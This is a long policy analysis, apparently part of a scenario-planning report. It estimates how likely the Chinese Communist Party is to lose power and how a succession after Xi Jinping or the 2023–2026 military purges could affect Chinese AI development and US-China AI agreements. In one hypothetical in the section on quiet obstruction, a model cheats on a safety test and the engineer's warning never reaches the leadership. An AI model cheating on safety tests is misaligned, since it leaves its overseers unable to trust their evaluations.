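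These failed predictions also discredit the forecasters' method more than their conclusion. Goldstone and Chang listed serious problems, many of them real, and inferred that the regime could not survive them. But bad loans, corruption and unrest are common in autocracies that last for decades. To do better, a forecaster would have to compare China with other regimes that had the same problems, including those that survived.

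### Horizons of 3, 10 and 20 years

A hazard rate between 1 and 3 percent a year seems reasonable for China. The upper end is the rate for party regimes in general. The lower end allows for the party's revolutionary origins, its survival of 1989 and an economy that is still growing. One-man rule is the main reason not to use a lower rate.

Over a three-year scenario, this gives a 3 to 9 percent chance that the party loses power. A writer can reasonably keep it in power throughout and state the assumption in a sentence.

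The chance that the party loses power within ten years is between 10 and 26 percent. A set of ten scenarios in which the party always survives therefore omits an event about as likely as many that such sets include. Adding one branch in which the party falls would be enough. Based on the record since 1946, that branch should probably involve force, and forced breakdowns have mostly led to another autocracy rather than to democracy.

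Over 20 years, the chance of regime change rises to between 18 and 46 percent. Continuity is still more likely than not, but relying on it is a large risk. *AI 2040* includes a decade of cooperation between Washington and Beijing and ends about 14 years from now. At these rates, there is a 13 to 35 percent chance that China will have a different regime by then.

These figures cover only the party's hold on power, and leaders fall much more often than regimes do. Geddes and colleagues found that, excluding natural deaths, autocratic leaders lasted about seven years on average before being removed, half as long as regimes. Xi has already been in office for twice the average for leaders, so over a ten-year scenario, a new general secretary is much more likely than a new system of government.

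## Succession after Xi Jinping

Xi Jinping is 73 and has named no successor. Loo (2026), in *China’s Communist Party pledges tighter discipline ahead of 2027 congress*, reports that observers widely expect him to seek a fourth five-year term at the congress in the second half of 2027. A full term would keep him in office until 2032, when he will be 79. Wu (2025), in *The Dictator’s Dilemma toward the 21st Party Congress*, thought it unrealistic to expect anything other than a fourth term, because Xi had already broken the two-term custom and faced no serious challenge.

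### Rules that worked once

After Mao died in 1976, the party tried to stop another leader from ruling for life. The state constitution of 1982 limited the president to two terms. The limit was weak because the presidency has few powers and Deng Xiaoping, who led China in the 1980s, never held it. But from 1993 the party gave the same person the presidency, the general secretaryship and the chair of the Central Military Commission, and by custom the two-term limit came to cover all three posts.

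In *After Xi* (2021), a joint study by CSIS and the Lowy Institute, Richard McGregor and Jude Blanchette show that party leaders often made the rules to suit themselves. In 1997 Jiang Zemin, then 71, removed a rival by announcing a retirement age of 70, and five years later he removed another by lowering it to 68. By their count, the party has managed only one complete and orderly handover, from Hu Jintao to Xi in 2012. Scholars soon described succession as a settled institution.

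Xi then dismantled the succession rules. In 2017 investigators detained one of the two younger officials who looked like possible heirs, and the other failed to win a seat on the Politburo Standing Committee. In 2018 the legislature abolished the presidential term limit. In 2022 Xi stayed on as party leader at 69. The legal scholar Ling Li points out that the 2018 amendment by itself only lets Xi remain ceremonial head of state, since his party posts never had a formal term limit. But it also showed the elite that he didn't intend to leave at the usual time.

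The succession customs depended on each leader being unable or unwilling to break them, so a scenario in which Xi retires on schedule in 2032 needs a reason for him to do so.

### The trouble with naming an heir

Neil Thomas explains why Xi is reluctant to name an heir in Asia Society's *Xi Jinping's Succession Dilemma* (2024). Once he does, officials will start to cultivate the heir, and Xi may become a lame duck. Allies he passes over may resent the choice, and opponents would have somebody to rally around in a crisis. The position is also risky for the heir. Czin notes in *Plotting the Course to Xi's Fourth Term* (2025) that every heir apparent in the history of the People's Republic, except Hu Jintao and Xi, ended up dead, purged, arrested or sidelined.

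Retirement can also be dangerous for autocrats. Alexandre Debs and Hein Goemans found that 41 percent suffer exile, prison or death within a year of leaving office, compared with 7 percent of democratic leaders. Xi's anti-corruption campaign has made him hundreds of powerful enemies. He could retire safely only if a loyal successor protected him, but if he were strong enough to install one, he would also be strong enough to stay in office.

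Research on other autocracies suggests that clear succession rules would help. Erica Frantz and Elizabeth Stein, whom McGregor and Blanchette quote, found that such rules protect dictators from coups because ambitious officials can wait their turn. Meng (2021) argues in *Winning the Game of Thrones* that a good rule must let the old leader leave safely and give the new one enough power to take over. Her related book draws on sub-Saharan Africa after independence, where few ruling parties had nearly as much reach as the Chinese party. The Chinese party may need such a rule less, because it already has a body that elects the leader. But its constitution names no line of succession, so ambitious officials have little idea when their turn will come.

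Naming an heir may have a different effect from adopting a general rule of succession. *Last step to the throne*, a mathematical model of rulers and their heirs, finds that a ruler tolerates his heir less as the heir grows stronger, but has less reason to replace him as his own death approaches. Conflict is therefore most likely in the middle of their relationship. Fixing the order of succession in advance can make conflict more likely, because the ruler can no longer choose someone else. An heir whom Xi named in 2027 might be in most danger around 2030 or 2031, when several AI scenarios reach their climax.

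Czin suggests watching at the 2027 congress for a civilian born in the 1960s or later who holds both a Standing Committee seat and a vice-chairmanship of the Central Military Commission. Xi has been the only civilian on the commission since 2012. Ding Xuexiang, born in 1962, is the only current Standing Committee member young enough to stay under the old age limit, and Al Majalla's *Xi Jinping and China’s deferred succession question* (2026) describes him as overseeing advanced technology and AI. The official in charge of AI policy could therefore be a contender to succeed Xi.

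Others look for a successor among younger officials. In *Xi Jinping knows what kind of successor he is looking for* (2026), the Chinese writer Deng Yuwen describes officials born in the 1970s moving into governors' posts. One of them, Zhu Junmin, born in 1972, became acting mayor of Shanghai in September 2026. Deng doubts that an agreed candidate will emerge before the 2027 party congress. Xi joined the Standing Committee at 54 and took over five years later. To follow the same timetable, Zhu would have to join in 2027, at about 55. If nobody his age joins then, anyone who took over in 2032 would have to be older or less prepared.

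### Four scenarios from 2021

McGregor and Blanchette, in CSIS and the Lowy Institute's study, set out four ways the Xi era could end and declined to rank them.

The earliest succession scenario was an orderly retirement in 2022, which didn't happen. The reasoning was that Xi might step down once he had finished restructuring the party, or if he feared that blocking everyone's promotion would provoke a revolt. Both arguments could still apply, but five more years of evidence count against them.

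The next scenario was a planned retirement in 2027 or 2032. They suggested that Xi might keep the presidency or the army post, and expected him to keep enormous power even if he gave up every title, as Deng did after 1989. A successor for 2027, they wrote, would almost certainly have to join the Standing Committee in 2022 and be under 63. Only Ding met both conditions, and he has no military post. Such a retirement would give China two leaders, and foreign governments would have to find out whether the new general secretary could make agreements without consulting Xi.

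McGregor and Blanchette considered the chance of a coup or leadership challenge exceedingly small without a systemic crisis. Senior officials can hardly meet or talk without Xi's security services noticing. Even in a formal vote, nobody knows how many others would oppose him until somebody speaks first. But insiders are still the main threat to autocrats in general, and Thomas cites research by Milan Svolik showing that they remove two-thirds of those who are deposed.

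Their last scenario was sudden death or incapacity, the only one of the four that becomes more likely every year without anyone making a decision. The party constitution at least specifies who elects a new general secretary after a death. The two found no public procedure for filling the party and army posts if Xi were alive but unable to work. His allies would have reason to hide his condition, and his enemies would have to guess whether he might recover. Outsiders might notice a premier missing from scheduled meetings, changes to the television news, internet outages or unexplained flight cancellations.

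Xi could also lose some of his power without leaving office. *Terminal Authority* is a 2025 assessment for the Jamestown Foundation, an American research group, of whether Xi was in charge, diminished or finished. Ajirotutu, Cheung and colleagues looked for signs of trouble in the army, the security services, the propaganda system, the party's personnel bureaucracy and the families of the party's founders. They concluded that Xi still dominated, but that they could no longer rule out a gradual splintering of the elite around him. A diminished Xi could still sign an AI agreement, though ministries and generals might feel freer to ignore it.

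That judgement dates from July 2025, when General Zhang Youxia was rumoured to be the most plausible challenger. Zhang has since lost his place on the Central Military Commission, which could mean that Xi was strong enough to remove him, or that Xi saw him as a threat.

### After Mao, 1976 to 1978

Mao is the only dominant leader of Communist China to have died in office. He had settled on Hua Guofeng, a fairly obscure official, as his successor only five months before his death. Hua's most visible rivals were the Gang of Four, a radical group that included Mao's wife, Jiang Qing. The group had much influence over propaganda but little over the army.

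Mao died on 9 September 1976. On 6 October, Hua Guofeng called three of the Gang of Four to a meeting in the leadership compound, where guards arrested them. Other guards arrested the fourth, Jiang Qing, at her home. The defence minister, Ye Jianying, and the head of the leaders' bodyguard had helped plan the operation. The rest of the Politburo learned of it afterwards and approved the arrests and Hua's promotion to chairman of the party and its military commission.

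Hua's victory didn't last. Deng Xiaoping, whom Mao had dismissed in the spring of 1976, returned to office in July 1977 and was the most powerful man in China by the end of 1978. Hua kept the title of party chairman until 1981.

Joseph Torigian, in *Prestige, Manipulation, and Coercion* (2022), argues that personal standing, control of the selection process and control of armed men decide succession struggles more than policies or votes do. Hua Guofeng and Deng Xiaoping both wanted to revise Mao's policies, but Deng had the advantage of his standing among veterans of the revolution. If Torigian is right, the contenders' views on AI would be a poor guide to who will win.

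The struggle had less effect on China's weapons programme than one might expect. China carried out nuclear tests on 26 September, 17 October and 17 November 1976, the second of them eleven days after the arrests. A technical programme that already had its money, staff and schedule could apparently continue while the leaders fought. But this doesn't show that anyone could have started a new programme in those months.

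China kept some of its foreign commitments and dropped others. The opening to the United States that Mao had begun survived and led to full diplomatic relations, which the two governments announced on 15 December 1978, three days before the party meeting that confirmed Deng's rise. But in July 1978 China had cut off aid to Albania, its closest ally of the 1960s. In early 1979 Deng invaded Vietnam, according to Torigian partly to prove his control over the army.

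A succession after Xi would differ from the one after Mao in at least two ways. First, Mao left an exhausted country and many officials whom he had persecuted, so a change of course was popular. Xi's successors will mostly owe him their careers, and Thomas expects them to keep more of his policies if China is doing well when he leaves power. Second, nobody alive has Deng's standing. Since the contenders will have less prestige, control of the guards and of the procedure may matter more.

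### Fifty-two votes

The Politburo convenes the plenum that elects a general secretary, but the general secretary convenes the Politburo, so it is unclear who would start the process if the post were vacant. Thomas suggests in the Asia Society paper that Cai Qi, who runs the party's Secretariat and its General Office, could claim the right to convene the Politburo. Cai would probably also be the first senior leader to hear that Xi was ill.

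Thomas then calculates the smallest group that could choose a leader. A Politburo meeting needs 13 of its 24 members. A Central Committee plenum needs a majority of the 205 full members, or 103, and a majority of those present can take a decision. So 52 people could choose a leader if they included 13 Politburo members. Xinhua recorded only 162 full members at the October 2026 plenum. If the party counted only those seats, 42 votes would be enough.

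Nobody would want to take power this way, since a leader supported by only a quarter of the committee would invite a challenge. But the calculation shows how much depends on who calls the meeting and who can attend.

It is harder to say who those people would be. In 2024 Thomas thought officials with ties to Xi from Fujian province were best placed to use force, partly because they seemed to include two senior officers, He Weidong and Miao Hua, but both were gone by the summer of 2025. A scenario set in 2030 should probably describe the offices that matter without naming who holds them.

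### When dictators die

Most dictatorships outlive a leader who dies in office. *When dictators die, stability reigns* (2016) reports a study by Erica Frantz and Andrea Kendall-Taylor of all 79 dictators who died in office between 1946 and 2012. The regime survived through the following year in 87 percent of cases. When leaders left office in other ways, including coups, civil wars and foreign intervention, the figure was 43 percent. Kendall-Taylor concludes in *When Dictators Die* that a leader's death, unlike most changes of leadership, does not create an opening for regime change.

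The gap between 87 and 43 percent exaggerates how safe a natural death is. A foreign invasion or a civil war often removes the leader and the regime together, so many of those exits result from the regime's collapse rather than cause it. The 87 percent figure is more useful on its own. It implies about ten of the 79 regimes fell, and with so few cases the true survival rate could plausibly be anywhere from 78 to 93 percent.

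The finding seems to apply to China, because officials there have careers to protect and the party gives them a way to choose another leader without changing the system. Personalist rule doesn't seem to reverse the result. In Meduza's *A very grim portrait* (2023), a researcher says that personalist leaders who have held office for 20 years mostly leave by dying, and that their regimes usually survive, though with some instability. Xi would reach 20 years in office in 2032.

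But a regime can stay intact during a serious crisis. The Communist Party still governed a year after Mao's death, so by this measure the regime survived, even though guards had arrested his widow and his chosen successor was losing power. The study is good evidence that the party would outlast Xi, but it provides very little evidence about whether the elite would stay united or who would be in charge.

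### The chance of a vacancy

The life table of the US Social Security Administration gives a man of 73 about a 3 percent chance of dying within a year, and a man of 80 about 6 percent. An American table is a reasonable stand-in because men's life expectancy is similar in the two countries. The risk grows by roughly a tenth with each year of age, so the chance that an average man of Xi's age survives the four years from 2027 to 2030 is

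0.970 × 0.967 × 0.964 × 0.960 ≈ 0.87.

That leaves a 13 percent chance of death by the end of 2030. Continuing to the end of 2035 gives 34 percent.

Xi has the best medical care in China, and his father lived to 88, but McGregor and Blanchette mention a history of smoking, excess weight and a stressful job. Halving the table's death rates for an average man gives a 7 percent chance that Xi dies by 2030 and a 19 percent chance by 2035, which is a reasonable lower bound.

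The probabilities of Xi leaving office for reasons other than death are guesses. The figures below assume one disabling illness for every four deaths, a 0.5 to 1 percent chance each year that rivals remove him, and a 20 percent chance that he steps down at the 2032 congress if he is still in office then.

Some vacancies will lead to a succession crisis, a struggle over who rules next. Nine leaders of the Soviet, Chinese and Vietnamese parties have died in office while their party governed. After Lenin, Stalin and Mao died, the winners arrested or expelled a leading contender. The other six transfers were fairly smooth. That suggests a crisis in a third of cases, but Xi's power is closer to that of Lenin, Stalin and Mao than to that of most of the other six, so the table uses a range of one-third to two-thirds for the chance that a vacancy leads to a crisis.

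| Event | By end of 2030 | By end of 2035 |
|---|---|---|
| Death | 7–13% | 19–34% |
| Death, disabling illness or removal | 10–20% | 26–46% |
| Any departure, including retirement in 2032 | 10–20% | 41–57% |
| Succession crisis after an unplanned departure | 3–13% | 9–31% |

The figure in the last row is too low if a succession can also fail after a planned retirement, as Hua Guofeng's did after Mao's death. It also leaves out any succession struggle that starts while Xi is still in office.

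These figures imply only a 2 to 5 percent chance that death, illness or rivals end Xi's rule before 2028, which fits the general expectation that he will serve a fourth term. For scenarios that run to 2035, they support assuming that somebody else is about as likely as not to lead the party by then. Yet if 13 percent of unplanned vacancies brought down the regime, as in Frantz and Kendall-Taylor's sample, succession would add only about 3 to 6 percentage points to the chance of regime change by 2035.

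### An interregnum in 2029

A branch built on these figures could begin with Xi having a disabling stroke in March 2029, when Chinese models are a few months behind American ones and the two countries have agreed to tell each other about their largest training runs. The public hears nothing for the first two weeks. The head of the General Office knows, as do Xi's doctors and bodyguards and probably most of the Standing Committee.

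Training runs already under way would continue during a succession struggle. A company with its own chips and electricity doesn't need the general secretary's permission to keep a run going, and stopping one might attract more attention than finishing it. New data centres and large transfers of chips would be more likely to stall, because an official who approved one could later find that he had helped the losing side. A struggle of a few weeks would hardly slow Chinese AI development, but one that lasted two years, as after Mao, could delay it by several months.

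During a succession, the deployment of AI would depend on which institution was using it. Regulators could keep approving civilian products under existing rules. The army is the greatest problem, because its chain of command ends with the chair of the Central Military Commission, and only the Central Committee can fill that post. In late 2026 the commission had one member besides Xi. Unless the 2027 congress fills the empty seats, the decision to switch on a new targeting system might fall to a single general, who could refuse to make it. The security services might act faster. A contender who controlled them could use AI to read his rivals' messages, and the engineers who received the order would have no safe way to check whether he had the authority to give it.

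China could still legally conclude a treaty during a succession struggle. The State Council can negotiate one, the legislature's Standing Committee can approve it, and if the presidency is vacant, the vice-president becomes president and can ratify it. But no one would have the political authority to conclude one, because no contender could safely be seen making concessions.

Electing a new general secretary would end only part of the uncertainty. *In the Shadows of Great Men*, by Jiang, Tianyang Xi and Xie, argues that ageing leaders' attempts to manage their succession limit the next leader's power, but only for a time. Xi Jinping's successor would probably have to share decisions with Xi's other protégés for some years. Thomas thinks such a leader might seek calmer relations with Washington to deal with problems at home, or stage a show of force to prove that he controls the army. A leader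 who took either course could still want strong AI.

### Agreements across a change of leader

A succession could disrupt new arrangements on AI between the United States and China. In September 2026, after a summit between Xi and Donald Trump, Washington announced a channel for AI incidents and a dialogue on advanced AI, Axios reported. The incident channel is useful only if someone on the Chinese side is authorized to answer it. If every reply needs approval from the top leadership, replies could stop during the weeks of a succession, when a misunderstanding would be most dangerous. Beijing could avoid this by giving a named office standing permission to send and confirm basic facts.

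Promises to limit AI would be harder to preserve under a new leader. *Interests, Institutions, and the Reliability of International Commitments* (Leeds, Mattes and Vogel, 2009) examines when states break their military alliances. It finds that in non-democracies, violations were more likely when a new leader relied on different groups in society for support, while in democracies such a change made little difference. The survival of an AI agreement would therefore depend largely on whose support Xi's successor needs. A protégé backed by the same officials, generals and state firms would have less reason to abandon it than an outsider who rose by attacking Xi's record.

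Alliances are an imperfect guide to AI agreements because an ally that fails to join a war breaks its promise in public, whereas a government could exceed a training limit for months before anyone noticed. China's conduct in 1978 also suggests that interests matter as much as coalitions. Deng dropped Albania, which had little left to offer, and drew closer to the United States, which could help against the Soviet Union.

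In the repeated game described earlier, where both sides value next year's cooperation at 0.8 and the threshold is 0.75, cooperation breaks down once the annual chance that a new leader will abandon the deal exceeds 6.25 percent. By the estimates above, the chance of an unplanned change of leader in Beijing is about 2 to 5 percent in 2027 and 5 to 9 percent by 2035. If both sides expected any new leader to abandon the deal, it could fail in the early 2030s while Xi was still in office. If they expected only half of possible successors to do so, the risk would stay below 5 percent a year and the deal would hold.

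The payoffs in that game are invented, so the dates mean little. But the comparison gives American negotiators a reason to seek more than Xi's signature. A public endorsement by the whole Politburo would commit most of the likely contenders for his job to the agreement and make it more awkward for them to campaign against it later.

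## The purges of 2023 to 2026 and conflict within the elite

A struggle at the top of the party could also begin while Xi is still in office. In just over three years he has removed most of the generals he chose to run the army. China specialists disagree about whether these removals make a struggle less likely or show that one is already under way.

### From the Rocket Force to the Fifth Plenum

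Xi's first campaign against corruption in the army, from 2012 to 2015, mostly caught officers in regional posts. Wuthnow (2026), in *Why Is Xi Still Purging His Generals?*, dates the second campaign from July 2023, when Xi dismissed the leaders of the Rocket Force, which operates China's nuclear and long-range missiles. Investigators moved on to the department that buys the army's weapons, and in June 2024 the party expelled two former defence ministers for soliciting "huge sums of money". In a speech that month, Xi told senior officers to widen the search. Before the speech, 13 of the 15 purged officers on an American government list had come from the Rocket Force or weapons buying. Of the 25 purged between the speech and the end of 2025, 21 came from elsewhere.

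In October 2025 the party expelled nine more generals, including He Weidong, a vice-chairman of the Central Military Commission, and Miao Hua, who ran the army's political department. When the Central Committee met later that month, 37 full members were absent, and the East Asian Institute's *China's Fourth Plenum 2025* (2026) counted 27 officers among them.

On 24 January 2026 the defence ministry announced investigations of Zhang Youxia, the country's highest-ranking general, and Liu Zhenli, the chief of the joint staff. Zhang was the son of a revolutionary hero, an old associate of Xi and one of the few senior officers who had fought in a war. On 28 August Beijing removed both men from the state's military commission, which mirrors the party's, according to AsiaOne's *China removes 2 top generals from supreme military command body* (2026). The party expelled them in September.

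Only 279 of the Central Committee's original 376 members attended the Fifth Plenum, held from 26 to 29 October 2026. The plenum confirmed a record 33 expulsions, 16 of them from the military. Antena 3, a Romanian broadcaster, counts 51 removals in Xi's third term, compared with 35 in his first and five in his second. The committee promoted Zhang Shengmin, the general who had led the investigations, to the Politburo, but left five of the seven seats on the Central Military Commission empty. Xi and Zhang hold the other two.

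CSIS's *Assessing Xi’s Unprecedented Purges of China’s Military* (2026), a collection of essays by specialists, lists 101 senior officers who had lost their posts or gone missing since 2022. One contributor, Taylor Fravel, calculated that this affected about 52 percent of the army's 176 leading positions. These figures cover only the top of the army.

The purges continued after the plenum. In November the national legislature ended the terms of nine members, according to Okezone's *China Luncurkan Fase Baru Kampanye Antikorupsi* (2026). Four were major generals who had resigned. They had served in the navy, the Rocket Force, a provincial command and the paramilitary police.

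### Industry and technology

Some of the civilians expelled in October had run organisations that a national AI programme might need. The Tribune's *CCP expels 33 Central Committee members as Xi Jinping's purge deepens*, which relays reporting from the Epoch Times, a newspaper hostile to the party, names former heads of the state companies for missiles, shipbuilding and nuclear power. It also names Jin Zhuanglong, a former minister of industry and information technology, and Lei Fanpei, a senior official in the party office that coordinates civilian and military technology. None of the people named heads an AI developer.

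Xi hasn't lowered his technological ambitions during the purges. IGCC's *Continuity and a Military Purge at China's Fourth Communist Party Plenum* notes that the communique of the October 2025 plenum called for faster development of drones and autonomous systems. At the time, investigators were examining the companies that would build them.

The purges seem to have disrupted new and complicated work more than routine work. In the CSIS collection, Bonny Lin notes that in 2024 the army launched exercises near Taiwan three or four days after an action that Beijing objected to. In April 2025, a month after the regional commander was detained, it took 19 days, though Lin accepts that the delay may have been political. But Suyash Desai found that the number of exercises near the Indian border barely changed, even though Xi had purged six senior officials there. These findings give some support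 to the expectation in the 2029 succession branch that existing AI training runs would continue while new projects stalled.

### Control or insecurity

Neil Thomas explains the purges through Xi's idea of "self-revolution", in which a one-party state corrects its own defects before they threaten its survival. The Tribune (2026) quotes Thomas as saying that Xi regards tougher discipline as essential to both political security and economic progress. On this reading, the purges are a sign of control, because Xi can remove almost anybody and is using that power to make the party obey.

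Chong Ja Ian, of the research centre Carnegie China, sees the purges as a sign of Xi's insecurity. He told the BBC, as Antena 3 reported, that the scale of the campaign would depend more on how safe Xi feels than on the amount of corruption. Yet Chong also said that Xi dismisses people at will and that his position is uncontested. He and Thomas therefore disagree more about Xi's motives than about his power.

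Xi's motives matter for any forecast longer than a year or two. If he is cleaning up the army, the purges should slow once he has the officers he wants. If he is afraid, they may never stop, because anyone he promotes gains the power to harm him.

Wuthnow tested four explanations against the careers of the 43 officers on the American list: a cleanup of one corrupt sector, a fight between factions, Xi's need to protect his power, and a broad effort to prepare the army for war. He thinks the last fits best because the purges spread to so many unconnected branches. He makes a partial exception for Zhang Youxia, whose standing might have worried Xi. But nearly every senior officer is responsible for readiness in some way, so almost any list of purged generals would fit the readiness explanation.

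*China's Communist Party Turns the Blade on Itself* (Wilson, 2026), an article on a left-wing site sympathetic to the party, rejects the idea of a power struggle because Xi had appointed these generals himself. But Xi could still have acted out of fear. Guoguang Wu, whom Wuthnow cites, compares him with Stalin, who kept purging to protect himself from real and imagined enemies.

The choice of targets offers some evidence about Xi's motives. Investigators looking for corruption would focus on procurement and the sale of promotions. A frightened leader would worry more about the people closest to him and the troops around the capital. Xi's purges have reached both kinds of target. Weapons buyers were purged early, but the 2026 list also includes Zhong Shaojun, a member of Xi's inner circle, and the Central Committee passed over a former commander of the Beijing garrison when it promoted new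 members.

The empty seats are also ambiguous. The plenum confirmed the expulsion of 24 full members but promoted only ten alternates, and Thomas wondered whether too many of the other alternates had political problems. Xi might not trust the available candidates, or he might be waiting for the congress in 2027. A better test will be how much of the new military commission is still in place at the end of 2029, after that congress. The cleanup explanation will look stronger if most of it remains, and fear will look more likely if Xi has already removed half.

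### How a leader becomes safe from his allies

In *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule* (2012), Svolik counted 316 authoritarian leaders who lost power by unconstitutional means between 1946 and 2008. Of the 303 whose fate he could establish, insiders removed 205, or 68 percent. Popular uprisings removed 32, another 30 stepped down under public pressure to democratise, assassins killed 20, and foreign powers removed 16. Svolik calls every removal by insiders a coup, whether or not soldiers took part, so his count includes Nikita Khrushchev, whom Leonid Brezhnev replaced in 1964.

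Kendall-Taylor and Frantz report in *The Rising Threat of Revolt in Autocracies* that a smaller share of autocrats have fallen to coups since the Cold War and a larger share to revolts. They attribute this partly to the decline of military regimes, which fell from 38 percent of autocracies between 1940 and 1990 to less than 10 percent.

Svolik's model explains why insiders are dangerous and why a few leaders escape the danger. A dictator can't govern alone, so he shares power with generals, ministers and party officials. No court can force him to keep that bargain, so his allies can only threaten to overthrow him if he breaks it.

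But a revolt may fail, and the allies often can't tell whether the dictator has broken the bargain. When he dismisses a general for corruption, he may be grabbing power, or the general may be corrupt. So the allies sometimes wait, and each power grab that goes unpunished makes the dictator stronger and the next revolt less likely to succeed. After several, the threat of revolt is no longer credible. Svolik calls dictators "contested autocrats" while their allies can still threaten them, and "established autocrats" once the allies no longer can.

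An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose the allies value their agreed share of power at 7, life under a leader who breaks the bargain at 5, a successful revolt at 10 and a failed one at 0. If a revolt has a 60 percent chance of success, it is worth 6 to them, so they will revolt against a leader who openly breaks the bargain but not against one who keeps it. Then the leader dismisses several of their friends, and they think there is a one in three chance that this is a grab for power. Waiting is worth (2 × 7 + 5)/3, or about 6.3, so they wait. If this dismissal lowers a revolt's chance of success to 52 percent and another lowers it to 44, a revolt is worth only 4.4, and they will now accept even an open breach. AI that could read officials' messages would make a successful revolt even less likely.

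A mass purge also makes obedience more dangerous. If each ally now has a 30 percent chance of arrest, which he values at 0, submitting is worth only 0.7 × 5, or 3.5, and a revolt worth 4.4 becomes attractive again. A leader who purges his allies therefore has to weaken them enough that revolt loses value faster than obedience does.

Xi looks like an established autocrat, since he removed his most powerful general without visible resistance. Insiders rarely overthrow such leaders. Svolik's examples are Stalin, who died of a stroke; Saddam Hussein, whom a foreign army removed; and Muammar Qaddafi, who fell to an uprising. The 68 percent figure is therefore a poor guide to Xi's own risk. Svolik's book, published in the year Xi took over, used China as an example of a dictatorship with regular, institutionalised changes of leader.

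Boix and Svolik (2009) argue in *The Foundations of Limited Authoritarian Government* that institutions restrain a dictator only if his allies can credibly threaten to rebel. By that argument, the Central Committee's right to choose the leader doesn't restrain Xi unless its members could act together against him. An established autocrat doesn't need to purge his allies to survive, so either Xi has another reason for the purges, such as preparing the army for war, or he doesn't know how safe he is.

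### Choosing weak allies

A leader can also choose allies who were never strong. In *Coalitions of the Weak* (2022), the political scientist Victor Shih argues that Mao did this in his later years. Mao promoted veterans compromised by their past support for one of his rivals, along with radical writers who had few friends in the army or the bureaucracy. None of them could threaten him, but the radicals were too weak to keep power after he died. Shih argues that the revolutionary veterans who replaced them also preferred weak successors, which left few people able to resist Xi.

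The argument fits the events of 1976 to 1978 well, though Shih has to infer much of Mao's motive from the appointments he made. Inkstick's *Archetypes of Autocracy, Part I* describes related work by Leber and colleagues on China's three changes of leader after Mao. They argue that an "old guard" with its own networks can restrain a new leader, provided its members trust one another enough to coordinate.

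Zhang Shengmin fits Shih's pattern. He has little command experience, and his investigations have probably made him many enemies in the army, so he would find it hard to lead a revolt. Choosing such people may make Xi safer while making the system more fragile. Meng and Paine, in *Power Sharing and Authoritarian Stability*, argue that regimes founded in rebellion last because their leaders share power peacefully with military elites. The party's founding generation is dead, but the habit of sharing power with generals may still have helped hold the party together, and Xi has now largely ended that habit.

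### Are the factions real?

Many accounts of the purges describe a fight between an older group around Zhang Youxia and a "Fujian clique" around He Weidong and Miao Hua. Wuthnow found that 18 of the 43 purged officers had some career connection with He. But only four of the 43 had served in the army group the clique supposedly came from, and some of He's close colleagues kept their jobs.

Even the figure of 18 may overstate the ties to He. Wuthnow counts two officers as connected if they served in the same command or the same region at the same time. If two officers had each served in two of China's five regional commands, chosen at random, they would have a 70 percent chance of sharing at least one. Requiring the dates to match would lower that chance, but many officers with no special relationship would still count as connected. Wuthnow also doesn't compare the purged officers with similar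 officers who were not purged, which he would need to do to show that ties to He were dangerous.

Shih, Christopher Adolph and Mingxing Liu found in *Getting Ahead in the Communist Party* (2012) that ties to top leaders helped Central Committee members rise, and found no evidence that economic growth under a member's management did. But Daniel Mattingly's study of 12,000 military promotions, which Wuthnow cites, found that the patronage networks of the commission's vice-chairmen became much less important under Xi.

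People who owe their jobs to the same patron won't necessarily act together. Members of a real faction would probably protect one another when one came under attack. Nobody in office publicly defended He Weidong or Zhang Youxia, although fear could explain that silence as easily as the absence of a faction. According to Mint, the party accused Zhang of forming factions, but it was already removing him at the time. Outside observers who search his career for old colleagues will always find some, so those ties are weak evidence of a faction.

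Chinese generals have formed factions in the past. John Culver, in the CSIS collection, describes a struggle in the army between 1989 and 1992, in which the half-brothers Yang Shangkun and Yang Baibing tried to sideline generals who had opposed using troops against protesters. Deng's supporters resisted, and the brothers lost their military posts. The evidence for two organised camps in that struggle is much stronger than for a Fujian clique.

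Outsiders also misjudge elite politics because they have so little information. Asia Sentinel's *Xi Retains Leadership After Power Struggle* interpreted the October 2025 plenum as a compromise between Xi's supporters and Zhang Youxia's. Three months later Zhang was under investigation. Hope (2026), in *State Media Signaled Purges Prior to Zhang Youxia’s Demise*, found hints of his fall in the army's newspaper, but wrote after the event and warns that analysts can often check such readings only in hindsight.

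Sources differ even on how many military officers remain on the Central Committee. CNA's *Military Purges at China's Fourth Plenum Have Implications for Readiness* (2025) found that 34 officers were still full members after the 2025 plenum. The 2026 plenum expelled at most 16 of them, which should leave at least 18. Yet The Tribune says that only two of the officers elected in 2022 still hold their seats. Officers who have disappeared without an announcement probably account for most of the difference.

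### Quiet obstruction

Conflict within the elite could affect AI without any open challenge to Xi. Officials could accept an order and carry out only part of it. In a January 2026 speech, Xi attacked officials who "comply outwardly while defying inwardly". The number of officials punished for box-ticking or passing the buck rose from 46,000 in 2023 to 118,000 in 2025, according to The Tribune, though stricter enforcement may explain much of the increase. Obstruction may also have reached the top of the army. Pacific Forum's *Xi Jinping's Latest Purge* (2026) mentions reports that Zhang Youxia tried to moderate the anti-corruption campaign.

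Suppose that in 2029 Xi orders companies and provinces to pool their best chips, as China's leader does in AI 2027. Nobody refuses, but the companies hand over older chips and say the new ones are faulty, and a provincial government delays a power line. Generals accept an AI system for planning operations but keep planning without it.

Xi would still control the security services and could arrest any of these people. But companies and local authorities would run the data centres day to day, and their engineers would have the models. A security officer can find out whom a manager has met, but would find it harder to tell whether a data centre is running at half capacity because of bad cables or because the manager wants it to. The national programme would slow down, though the companies' own projects might not. Xi could also sign an AI agreement and wrongly believe that China was keeping it,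 and foreign inspectors might know more about Chinese data centres than he did.

Fear would also affect what Xi heard about the dangers of AI. Thomas Christensen, in the CSIS collection, warns that if Xi removed generals for doubting the army's readiness, their successors will tell him only good news. The same might happen to an engineer's warning that a model had cheated on a safety test. Suppose the warning has to pass through the head of the engineer's laboratory, the company's chief executive, a minister and Xi's staff. If each of the four passes it on 80 percent of the time, it reaches Xi 41 percent of the time. If fear lowers that rate to 50 percent, it reaches him only 6 percent of the time. In AI 2027, evidence from Chinese researchers helps persuade the general secretary to offer concessions, but in this branch he would probably never see it.

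Fear could also lead officials to issue too many warnings. Khaama Press' *China's Record Party Purge* points out that the party now punishes officials for excessive caution as well as for mistakes. If Xi made AI safety a political priority, officials might report every minor fault to protect themselves, and his staff could miss the serious ones.

### An open split

In an open split, people who command their own forces would refuse Xi's orders or try to remove him. In 1989 the party leadership divided over the protests in Beijing, and Culver describes weeks of resistance inside the army before troops used lethal force. In the 2030s, a split might be caused by an order to attack Taiwan, or by an AI accident that senior leaders blamed on one another.

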